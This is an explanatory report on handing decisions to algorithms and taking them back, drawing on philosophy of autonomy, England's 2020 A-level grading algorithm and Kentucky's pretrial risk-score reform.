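# Taking decisions back from algorithms, and the legal protection of human agency

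## What it means to hand over a decision and take it back

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, today usually carried out by a computer. Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, social media companies use them to decide which posts a user sees first, and public bodies use them to grade and score people. Delegating a decision to an algorithm means letting it make the decision, or letting it make a recommendation that in practice settles the matter. People sometimes want these decisions back, and a decision is returned when a human again makes it instead of the algorithm. Lawmakers have begun to promise such returns. Some have also tried to protect people's ability to choose in the first place, when companies and governments can predict and steer their behaviour. The subject is hard because a human can sign off on a decision that an algorithm has in effect made.

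### From advice to automation

A phone can advise a driver by showing three routes across town, with an estimated time for each, and leaving the driver to pick one, even a slower one. It can also make its recommendation the default by highlighting a single route and reading out the turns unless the driver taps another. The driver can still leave that route at any corner, but mostly doesn't. In a self-driving car, the passenger names a destination and the car does the rest. In *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*, the legal scholar Michal Gal lists the choice of route, and even when to stop for fuel, among the decisions such cars make.

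A driver who gets advice from an app still makes the decision, while full automation hands it over to the app. A default route is harder to classify, because whether the driver has delegated the decision depends almost entirely on what drivers do rather than on what the screen lets them do. If nearly everyone follows the highlighted line without looking at the rest of the map, then the app is choosing the route, whatever its maker calls it. The same problem arises when an institution calls a scoring tool advisory but its staff almost always follow its recommendations.

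### Delegation as a choice

Handing over the choice of route can be a sensible decision. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998; published in *Ethics* in 1999) explains why. The paper discusses spouses, judges and government agencies rather than software, but its account carries over fairly well. A person making a first-order decision weighs the options and picks one. In a second-order decision, the person chooses a strategy in advance for avoiding that weighing or making it easier. Examples include resolving never to borrow money, driving the same road to work every morning although another would sometimes be quicker, and asking a wise friend to decide.

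Weighing options takes time and causes worry, and people often choose wrongly anyway, so a rational person tries to keep the combined burden of deciding and harm from mistakes low. Strategies for doing this differ in when they require effort. A rule takes a lot of thought to set up but very little to apply. Delegation takes little effort from the delegator at either stage because someone else does the work, and it makes sense when the delegate is trustworthy and likely to decide better.

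Delegating to software removes one ordinary reason for hesitation, which is unfairness to the delegate. When a husband leaves all the household decisions to his wife, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit see a problem of fairness even if she agrees, because she now carries the burden. A route planner can't be burdened. Their remedies for a bad delegate are harder to apply to software. A legislature can demote an agency to adviser, criticise it in public, overturn its decisions or take away its powers, and they suggest that an agency's awareness of that last possibility may be enough to keep it in line. A route planner has nothing to lose, but the firm that sells it does, so any discipline of this kind has to be aimed at the firm.

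Gal uses the term "choice paradox" for the fact that handing one's choices to an algorithm is itself a choice. Users who made that choice may still have grounds for complaint. Gal points out that they may not know which factors the algorithm weighs, or how heavily, whereas people who let a friend choose dinner know roughly what the friend likes. One tap at sign-up can also cover thousands of later decisions, in circumstances the user never pictured, so the tap may reflect a deliberate second-order decision or very little thought. Gal also suggests that deciding may be like a muscle, so that people who stop using it in one part of life get worse at it in others. Medicine now has some evidence on loss of skill.

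### Delegation that nobody chose

When a bank uses software to score loan applications, the bank has delegated the decision, not the applicant. Long before credit apps, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit noticed this pattern in law and custom, which often make the second-order decision for someone else, such as a prisoner or a young child. They connect the pattern with paternalism, which they describe as delegation without consent.

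People can gradually come to delegate decisions to a system even when no institution stands between them and it. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of over-reliance. In forced over-reliance, a person has to use the system because refusing would exclude them from something that matters. In passive over-reliance, the person could refuse but trusts the system too much or is too tired of managing every detail to do so. The paper cites an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people trusted a robot too much during an emergency evacuation, when one might expect them to look around for themselves.

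People often hand over decisions without noticing, by accepting a default. In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) discuss Oral Roberts University, which drew press attention in 2016 for making students wear Fitbit trackers in physical education. Activity data counted for up to a fifth of the grade. Students had previously recorded their exercise by hand, so they had to decide whether to write down 21 minutes of jogging as 21, 20 or, dishonestly, 30. The tracker removed that small judgement, though nobody seems to have chosen to remove it; the university wanted a more efficient record. Frischmann and Selinger add that people tend to stay with defaults out of inertia, and that defaults have more influence when an authority sets them.

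In *Digital Normativity*, Fourneret and Yvert (2019) borrow an idea from La Boétie, the sixteenth-century French writer on voluntary servitude, that people who lose a freedom notice the loss, while their grandchildren take the new arrangement for granted. On this view, people come to accept algorithms through habit, without being forced. The prediction about generations is speculative. It seems much easier to believe the more modest claim that people stop noticing a decision once software has made it for long enough.

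### Four ways back

A decision can return to human hands in at least four ways, and they differ in who has to act.

An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's output in a single case. For example, a driver can leave the route a navigation app suggests while the app keeps directing everyone else. In an institution, an override can be risky for the person who makes it. Fourneret and Yvert describe judges who receive a computed risk of reoffending before deciding on early release. A judge who goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong would have to explain why he ignored something that many people consider more objective than he is, whereas a judge who mistakenly follows it would not bear the blame alone. Fourneret and Yvert think this imbalance could grow until judges can disobey the algorithm only in theory.

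In review on request, the person affected by a decision asks a human to reconsider it. She can do this only if she knows that a decision was made and that she may ask for a review. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. Otherwise, the reviewer is rubber-stamping. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, note that under European data protection law a decision can still count as solely automated even though a human took part, if that human could not influence how the output became the result.

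A person opts out before the algorithm makes a decision, for example by switching off a personalised feed or closing a navigation app. The algorithm then no longer decides for that person. The value of opting out depends almost entirely on the alternatives that remain. A driver who closes the app in a town without road signs may be unable to find the destination.

Withdrawal takes the system away from everybody, or from a whole class of cases. Bhatt and Sargeant propose a partial form, called algorithmic resignation, in which an organisation designs its software to stop helping under certain conditions. A hospital or a law firm could block the output when a case looks unlike anything in the training data, or when the system's estimated uncertainty is high, and leave the matter to staff. A softer version adds friction, such as a warning that the user has to read first. In either version managers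 make the choice, and staff get the decision back even if they don't want it or can no longer make it well.

### Five conditions for a deliberate choice

All four routes move a decision from software to a person. Whether the person then chooses anything is a further question, and answering it takes some standard of what a deliberate choice is. A usable one has five conditions:

1. Awareness: the person knows that there is a decision to make.
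2. Alternatives: more than one real option is open.
3. Competence: the person can judge the options, which takes both skill and information.
4. Power: the person can make the choice take effect and last.
5. Freedom from manipulation: nobody is influencing the person by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement.

The list is a working test, devised for this report, for comparing the cases that follow. No court applies it, and no philosopher has proposed it in quite this form. The conditions come in degrees, and few everyday choices would fully meet all five. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues come closest to the list, with a scheme for machine learning that asks for competence, adequate information, a range of options, and freedom from pressures such as compulsion or manipulation. They build partly on a model of patients' decision-making capacity in which "choice" means being able to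 express a decision. That may be enough in a hospital where doctors must respect what the patient says, but not for a user who turns a setting off and finds it on again after the next update. The list therefore includes power as a separate condition.

The idea of awareness draws most on the work of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His 1971 article on free will, explained in course notes from Pomona College, begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug because he wants it, but he acts against his will because he wishes that desire did not move him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but has never considered whether he wants to be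 moved by it. Someone still scrolling at two in the morning may wish the urge did not move them, like the first addict, or may never have considered the question, like the second.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, describes the step the wanton leaves out as identification, in which a person stands back from a desire, accepts it, and so makes it their own. He writes that "without reflexivity we could not make decisions at all". He doesn't require the standing back to be slow or thoughtful. This matters for any test of human review, because an experienced official can make a real decision quickly.

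Frankfurt's account doesn't support the claim that agency requires alternatives, though, and it fits poorly with objections to manipulation. In the 1971 article he held that a person who acts on the will he wants to have is responsible whether or not he could have done otherwise. In the later lectures he bases responsibility for one's character on the present effort to manage oneself, however that character was formed. A user who wholeheartedly embraces a taste that a recommender system planted last year would therefore seem to be responsible for it.

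Those conditions come from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes autonomy depend on appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on. The man can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but he is not running his own life, so the options have to be worth having. For Raz, manipulation can corrupt the way a person reaches a decision even if it leaves every option in place. Frankfurt and Raz disagree here partly because they ask different questions. Frankfurt wanted to know when a person is responsible for an act. There is reason to require more than responsibility when testing whether a decision has really returned to someone, since an official can be responsible for a signature without having had a real choice.

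### Prediction and steering

None of the five conditions requires a choice to be unpredictable, although much of the unease about algorithms comes from how well they guess. A waiter who can predict a regular customer's order has not ordered for her. Compatibilists, who hold that an act can be free even if earlier causes settled it, think its freedom depends on whether it comes from the person's own desires and judgement, and predicting the act changes neither. In an extreme case, Frankfurt's willing addict will take the drug whatever he thinks about it, so anyone could predict that he will, but Frankfurt says he takes it freely because he is delighted with his craving. Incompatibilists, who think an act is free only if causes outside the person's control did not bring it about, will reject that verdict. But they object to how the act was caused, and a program's fairly good guesses about shopping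 habits provide little evidence about whether the universe is deterministic.

*Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* raises a different worry, about who does the determining. Frischmann and Selinger fear that "engineered determinism" would make people so predictable and easy to program that they would be acting out their lives instead of living them. They ask readers to imagine a network of smart devices that covers the Earth and gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. They argue that the system would keep that cost down by shaping what billions of people expect and want, so it would supply desires along with the means to satisfy them. They suspect that few people would build it. When they put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he was not so sure, and replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever,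 would be worth more than democracy.

The inhabitants of this world would presumably endorse their own desires, which makes it a hard case for Frankfurt. Frischmann and Selinger answer that preferences the machine produced can't be used to justify the machine. They grant that every upbringing also produces preferences, including the preference for free will, but claim that this leaves the inquiry intact. That claim needs a little more argument. It could be supported by distinguishing influences that leave people able to examine and revise what they want from influences that take this ability away. Their 2018 book points in that direction when it defines free will as a capability to reflect on and determine one's own beliefs and preferences. They also concede that people are not fully programmable and probably never will be, but they worry about partial losses along the way. Their remedy includes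 a "freedom to be off", meaning access to surroundings where people can live without constant engineering.

This argument depends mostly on steering, which is different from prediction. Steering changes at least one of a person's options, information and desires, while a forecast kept in a sealed envelope changes none of them. Frischmann and Selinger discuss an imaginary app, by the designer Dor Tal, that shows how easily prediction can lead to steering. The app predicts from messages and posts that a man's girlfriend is about to be sad. It then advises him to buy flowers, and later an engagement ring, which steers him and, through him, her. Prediction makes steering easier and better targeted, and steering can also affect prediction. Fourneret and Yvert observe that software's recommendations, based on past purchases, influence the next purchases, which then become data. A system may therefore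 be accurate partly because it has influenced the behavior it predicts.

People can be steered without being manipulated. Road signs and warnings about black ice steer drivers by giving them information to judge. Prediction, in turn, can do harm even when nobody tries to change a person's mind. When a bank rejects an applicant because software predicts she will default, it takes away one of her options without changing what she wants.

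Legal protection comes in four broad kinds, which bear on different parts of this problem:

- Rights to human intervention let a person demand that a human look at an automated decision about them. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains the best-known one.
- Duties of human decision require an institution to have a human make certain decisions, whether or not anyone asks.
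- Bans on manipulation forbid some ways of distorting people's choices, usually under a narrower definition than the one in the list of conditions.
- Rights over one's own mind would protect mental processes themselves from technological reading or interference. The broadest proposal goes by the name of cognitive liberty.

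## England's 2020 exam grades: from algorithm back to teachers

In August 2020 England withdrew an algorithm from its national exam system, four days after students received their grades from it. The grades were for A-levels, which most English university applicants take at 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Universities usually make offers that depend on particular grades, so an applicant who gets a B instead of an A can lose a place.

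The government had cancelled that summer's exams on 18 March because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding them with social distancing, according to the transcript of its hearing before the House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). Its second choice was to delay the exams, and its third was to use calculated grades. The education secretary chose calculated grades and directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades as close as possible to earlier years. That largely ruled out using teachers' predictions without adjustment, because teachers tend to predict generously.

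### What schools submitted

For each subject, schools sent the exam boards a judgement of the grade each pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Two teachers had to sign off the judgements, the head had to declare them correct, and nobody was to discuss them with pupils or parents.

Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their pupils more than the grades they predicted. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) summarises earlier research in which about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. The same predictions correlated with actual results at between 0.76 and 0.85, so teachers knew fairly well which of their pupils were stronger. A teacher can overestimate everyone by a grade and still put them in the right order. For most classes,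 Ofqual therefore used statistics to set the grades and teachers' rankings to decide which pupils received them.

### How the model worked

1. Past results: the calculation started from the share of the school's pupils who had reached each grade or better in that subject over the previous three years.
2. Prior attainment: Ofqual compared this year's pupils with their predecessors by their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. A national table sorted pupils into ten bands by average GCSE score and showed how each band had gone on to do at A-level. In Ofqual's worked example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, against 6.7% of the fifth band. Applying the table to both groups gave an expected share for each.
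3. Adjustment: the predicted share at each grade or better was the past share + match rate × (expected share for this year's pupils − expected share for past pupils). The match rate was the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, either this year or in the past, whichever was lower.
4. Ranking: the exam boards laid the teachers' rank order over the predicted shares, and each pupil got the grade at their place in the line.
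5. National adjustment: each pupil received a notional mark based on their position within the grade. The boards then set national cut-offs on those marks to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction, which could move pupils near a boundary.

Suppose 25 pupils are taking history at a school that entered 75 for the subject over the previous three years. None of the 75 got an A*, and 8% got an A. This year's class did somewhat better at GCSE, so the national table predicts 19% at A or better, against 14% for the earlier pupils. With a match rate of 0.8, the prediction for A or better is 8 + 0.8 × (19 − 14) = 12%, or three pupils. The table for this example shows the other grades, calculated the same way, without the national adjustment.

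| Grade | Past pupils at this grade or better | Predicted for 2020 | Ranks given this grade by the model | Ranks given this grade by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.8% | none | 1 |
| A | 8% | 12% | 1–3 | 2–5 |
| B | 32% | 36% | 4–9 | 6–12 |
| C | 68% | 72% | 10–18 | 13–20 |
| D | 92% | 96% | 19–24 | 21–25 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 25 | none |

Nine of the 25 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. Maya, who is ranked first, loses her A* because the model predicts only a fifth of an A* for the whole class. Her own GCSE results count only as part of the class's profile. Daniel, ranked fifth, drops from an A to a B. He would still get a B if the teachers had marked the whole class a grade higher or lower but kept the same ranking. At a school where the model predicted that 20% of pupils would get an A or better, the pupil ranked fifth out of 25 would get an A.

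Ofqual treated small classes differently, because a handful of past results predicts very little. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the past entry, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. From 15 up, the statistical prediction alone set the share of pupils getting each grade, and in between Ofqual blended the two. A class of three with nine past pupils has a harmonic mean of 4.5, so Maya would have kept her A* there. A class of ten with 30 past pupils has a harmonic mean of exactly 15, so the teachers' grades had no weight.

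### The results of 13 August

The algorithm kept grades close to the previous year's, as the education secretary had asked. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades in England were A or A*. The teachers' grades would have raised that share to 37.7% in 2020, but the algorithm held it to 27.6%. It lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had submitted, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%.

Most students take several A-levels, so the share of students who had a grade lowered was larger than the share of grades that were lowered. The counts in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) imply that about two thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered.

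The government's defence was that teachers had been central throughout. The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) called the teachers' grades an integral part of the process, and said that about 60% of them matched the final grade and 96% came within one grade of it. But this agreement is little evidence that the teachers' grades influenced the results. In a class like Daniel's, the formula does not use the teachers' grades, so a match means only that the statistics happened to produce the same grade. The teachers did influence results through the ranking, which is one reason it is disputed whether these were automated decisions under Article 22.

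### Fair between schools, unfair to pupils

The case for the algorithm was that it would make grades comparable between schools and between years. Some schools grade more generously than others, and Ofqual had no time to train thousands of them to a common standard. Without adjustment, pupils at strict schools would lose university places to equally good pupils at lenient ones. Inflated grades would also give 2020's pupils an advantage over students from the years before and after, who were competing for places and jobs with grades from ordinary exams. The inflation could be large. Ofqual cites GCSE English in 2011, when teachers predicted that 77% of one exam board's pupils would get a C or better, and 65% did.

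Roger Taylor recalled in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that the teaching unions had backed the approach beforehand and that 89% of consultation respondents had agreed with its aims. But only 54% had agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades, the part of the approach that later caused the trouble.

Ofqual had also tested the model on 2019 data. It put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding very small entries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, and an error of one grade is enough for a student to lose a university place.

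The main objection was that the algorithm judged pupils by how others at their school had done. The clearest cases were bright students at historically weak schools, which Taylor estimated affected about 0.2% of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of these grades deserved changing, so it relied on appeals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found little human review of individual results before release, and described the public concern about such cases as predictable.

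The objection also applies to students who weren't outliers. At the hearing Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would miss it because of their own answers in an exam. In 2020 the rankings and statistics determined which 200 missed it. The totals could be equally accurate, but the 200 in 2020 would have a complaint that those in a normal year would not. Taylor eventually reached much the same conclusion, arguing in his written statement that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had no chance to affect their fate in a fair test.

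Another complaint concerned private schools, which kept more of their teachers' generous grades because they teach more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 5.4 percentage points from 2019, while the share at sixth-form colleges, which are large and state-funded, rose by 0.2. Taylor admitted that Ofqual had known about the problem but found no solution. He also argued that standardisation still left private schools with less of an advantage than unadjusted teachers' grades would have. The figures support him on this comparison, since the gap in top grades between the two kinds of school was about 21 points in 2019, 27 under the algorithm and 29 after its withdrawal. Some of the last increase probably occurred because private schools have more pupils close to the top grades.

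### Four days in August

Scotland abandoned its own standardised grades shortly before England published. The education secretary responded by promising English students a new kind of appeal, based on their mock exams. Ofqual doubted that this could produce valid grades, but it published criteria for the appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that the education secretary's office had agreed the criteria, but that the education secretary rang that evening to say they did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at around ten that night. It expected the appeals to give 85 or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, while a small number would miss out because they could not appeal this way.

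On Monday 17 August 2020, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised and announced that students would get the higher of their teachers' grade and the algorithm's (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). Who made the decision is still a little unclear. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had made it on the Sunday evening, but the exam boards' joint body, JCQ (2020), credits the education ministers.

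The share of A-level grades at A or above rose 12.9 percentage points from 2019, to about 38%. The teachers' grade became final for 97.8% of A-level entries. The algorithm's grade still stood for the other 15,939, where it was higher than the teachers' grade.

### Old answers to a different question

The exam boards went back to the grades that schools had sent in June, and no teacher graded anyone again in those four days. When schools sent the grades, everyone involved expected Ofqual to process them further. In its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), Ofqual had told schools that it would standardise all grades and that adjustments were highly likely. The reversal also changed which of the teachers' judgements mattered. Under the algorithm, Daniel's result depended on whether his teachers ranked him third or fifth, and hardly at all on whether they gave him an A or a B. After 17 August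 it depended on the grade they had given him, and the ranking that some teachers had agonised over no longer counted.

It can reasonably be argued that this doesn't matter, because schools had to say what grade each pupil would most likely have got, and the right answer doesn't depend on how it is later used. The schools' grades also look like serious professional work. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) found in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that they were about half a grade higher than the results of earlier years, but otherwise related to pupils' backgrounds and past attainment in much the same way.

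Predicting a pupil's grade and awarding one are different tasks. In Taylor's example, an A is the most likely grade for each of 1,000 students, so an honest teacher would predict 1,000 As where an exam would produce 800. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That is defensible when the predictions are evidence for a process that will correct for optimism. A teacher who knew that the grade was final might have made the same choice, but would have had to face the consequences for other pupils and other years.

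The reversal did not entirely free pupils from their school's history. Stratton and colleagues note that Ofqual had explained in its guidance how schools could use past performance to "sense check" their grades. Maya's teachers could well have hesitated over an A* for the same reason that the algorithm withheld it. Booth, in the trade newspaper *Schools Week*, also reported that a third of the staff who answered an Ofqual survey had felt "undue pressure" on their judgement.

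The teachers fell short on two of the five conditions, awareness and power. They did not know that they were setting final grades, and they gained the power to do so only after they had finished. Ofqual and the ministers made the deliberate choice in August, knowing what they were deciding and having other options, though very little time. They chose to give the teachers' earlier inputs a new role. To return the decision itself to the teachers, they would have had to tell schools that the grades would stand and ask them to confirm or revise each one, while universities were already filling their places.

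### Grading after 2020

Teachers came closer to really getting the decision back in 2021. When the government cancelled exams again that January, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The phrase worried the Office for Statistics Regulation, which feared that public bodies would now avoid useful models. This time teachers knew from the start that they were doing the grading. They based grades on work that pupils had produced, covering only what the school had been able to teach, and Ofqual intended the evidence to be open to outside checks. According to Ofqual's *Teacher judgements in 2021* (2021), its guidance drew on what staff had said about 2020. Exams returned in the summer of 2022, and Ofqual brought grades back down towards their 2019 level over that year and the next.

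## Bail decisions in Kentucky: judges drift away from the risk score

England's exam regulator publicly announced that it was taking grading back from an algorithm. Under a 2011 reform, Kentucky judges were supposed to rely more on a risk score when setting bail. They gradually returned to their earlier practices without any announcement, while the score stayed in use.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home until trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court, or an unsecured bond, on which defendants owe money only if they fail to appear. The judge can also demand money up front, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail.

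A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Kentucky has used such scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) describes the version in use when the reform began, which was a checklist. A court employee called a pretrial officer added up points for yes-or-no answers, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's booking into jail, the officer phoned a judge and described the person, the alleged offence and the risk level. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge.

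The reform, House Bill 463 (HB 463), took effect on 8 June 2011. Its bail section, *Pretrial release and bail options* in the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), made release without money up front the rule for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but for moderate risk the judge also had to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. Albright says the reform required judges to consider the score. The section's original wording mentions only risk, but by 2014 the Kentucky Revised Statutes explicitly required judges to consider the assessment. Judges kept the final say throughout, and to override the recommendation they only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

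HB 463 called for a large change in judges' bail decisions. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the reform only 32% of defendants got bail without money. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4, rather than below 14. The legislature therefore wanted judges to tolerate more risk, which is different from measuring it better.

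### A change that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) studied the reform using records of more than a million criminal cases. She compared the trends before and after the reform, a method called an interrupted time series. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways".

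The effect on who got out of jail was much smaller, and it also faded over time. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rise in releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants at 4 points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the rise would have been 37 points. The effect on releases was probably small partly because many defendants had already been paying their bail. Dropping the bail requirement saves these defendants money but doesn't change the release rate. Stevenson also found that the extra releases came with more missed court dates and more pretrial crime.

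Stevenson's design explains the jump better than the slow decline that followed. Little besides the reform could have changed bail so abruptly in June 2011, although HB 463 had other parts that could affect releases, such as a $100 credit toward bail for each day in jail. The decline lasted more than four years and has many more possible causes, including the replacement of the checklist with another scoring tool in 2013.

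### Cover for a lenient decision

Albright's study offers an explanation of why judges responded. Most of them already heard the risk level before June 2011, so HB 463 mainly added a recommendation. If judges cared only about information, the recommendation should have changed nothing. Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 15 points from a base of 31%, so even at this early stage judges were departing from it in roughly half the cases it covered.

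Albright also compared cases just either side of the cut-off. After the reform, a defendant who scored 13 was 13.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money than a similar defendant who scored 14. The gap had been 6.1 percentage points before the reform, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because people above the cut-off more often had a felony record. That leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation. Some judges may not have heard risk levels before 2011. Albright estimates that officers and judges discussed them in about 81% of cases, and correcting for this lowers the effect to 6.2 percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from people on minor charges who scored zero. Judges could have learned almost nothing from the label "low risk" in those cases, yet bail without money still rose by 14 or 15 percentage points.

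Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Fourneret and Yvert's worry about judges who dare not disobey a risk score rests on the same incentive, but in Kentucky it pushed judges towards leniency. The data also fit a simpler account, in which judges followed the recommendation to comply with a statute. Neither account explains very well why judges later drifted away from the recommendations, because the statute and whatever protection from blame it gave remained in 2016.

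### Same score, different county

Before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk scores got bail without money at about the same rate. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it. The recommendation raised white defendants' chances by 17.5 points and Black defendants' chances by 9.4 points.

Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright let the response to the reform vary by judge, the racial gap in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the reform. Their response was about 4 points weaker for every additional 10 points in the Black share of their defendants. Albright suggests that judges in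 more racially mixed places expected less political protection from the recommendation. Stevenson had earlier found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends, which is consistent with the gap coming mainly from differences between places.

So the gap could arise even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently in the same courtroom. Two people with the same score could still face different terms because of where the police arrested them. The differences between counties were still large years later. *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that in 2018, 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without financial conditions, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County. The mix of charges may explain some of that, but such a large difference between neighbouring counties under the same law suggests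 that local custom matters a great deal.

### What judges do with scores elsewhere

Kentucky's reform reached every judge at once, so neither Stevenson nor Albright had a randomised comparison. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores and judges' decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each case. The assessment scores nine factors covering age and criminal history, and a formula uses the scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, the local name for release on a promise to return.

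A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives the decisions in both groups:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
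| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In Dane County, judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points. Compliance figures from courts without a comparison group are therefore very weak evidence of influence, for the same reason that matches between teachers' grades and final grades were weak evidence in England. The overrides also mostly went in the opposite direction from Kentucky's. The formula tended to be harsher than the Dane County judges, who overrode it mainly to let people out.

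It is harder to tell whether the recommendation made decisions more accurate, because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved. Only the first can be observed directly, but the rate of the second equals the share of all defendants who would behave on a signature bond, minus the share who received one and did behave. Random assignment makes the share who would behave the same, on average, whether or not judges saw the recommendation, so this unknown cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They found no significant improvement from showing judges the recommendation. Following it automatically would have been worse than letting judges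 decide without it, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reach a much less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random. They compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had picked the same number of people to release. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

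The two studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis tested a finished recommendation, including its threshold for cash bail. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often if that threshold is too low.

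The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk.

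Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac, who found that a sentencing tool in Virginia lost influence over time too. They think this evidence should calm fears of automation bias, and it does count against the idea that judges defer to the scores more each year. But it doesn't show that judges think carefully about the scores, because a judge can also ignore a score without thinking.

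### Judgement or habit

Kentucky judges went back to relying on their own judgment over thousands of short phone calls, without anyone deciding to drop the score. In January 2025, the Kentucky Revised Statutes still included both the duty to consider the score and the presumption of release. At least three things could have been happening on the calls.

A judge may have overridden the recommendation for a reason in the case, such as a threat to a witness that the checklist didn't count. Such reasons can explain individual overrides, but they don't explain the trend well, because threats to witnesses presumably didn't become steadily more common after 2011.

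Or the judge may have changed policy. A judge who had seen several released defendants fail to return could reasonably conclude that the legislature's cut-off was too lenient and decide to require money bail more often. That would be a deliberate choice about a whole class of cases, even if each later call took two minutes. Less flatteringly, the mid-Atlantic findings suggest that a single frightening case could be enough to cause the same change.

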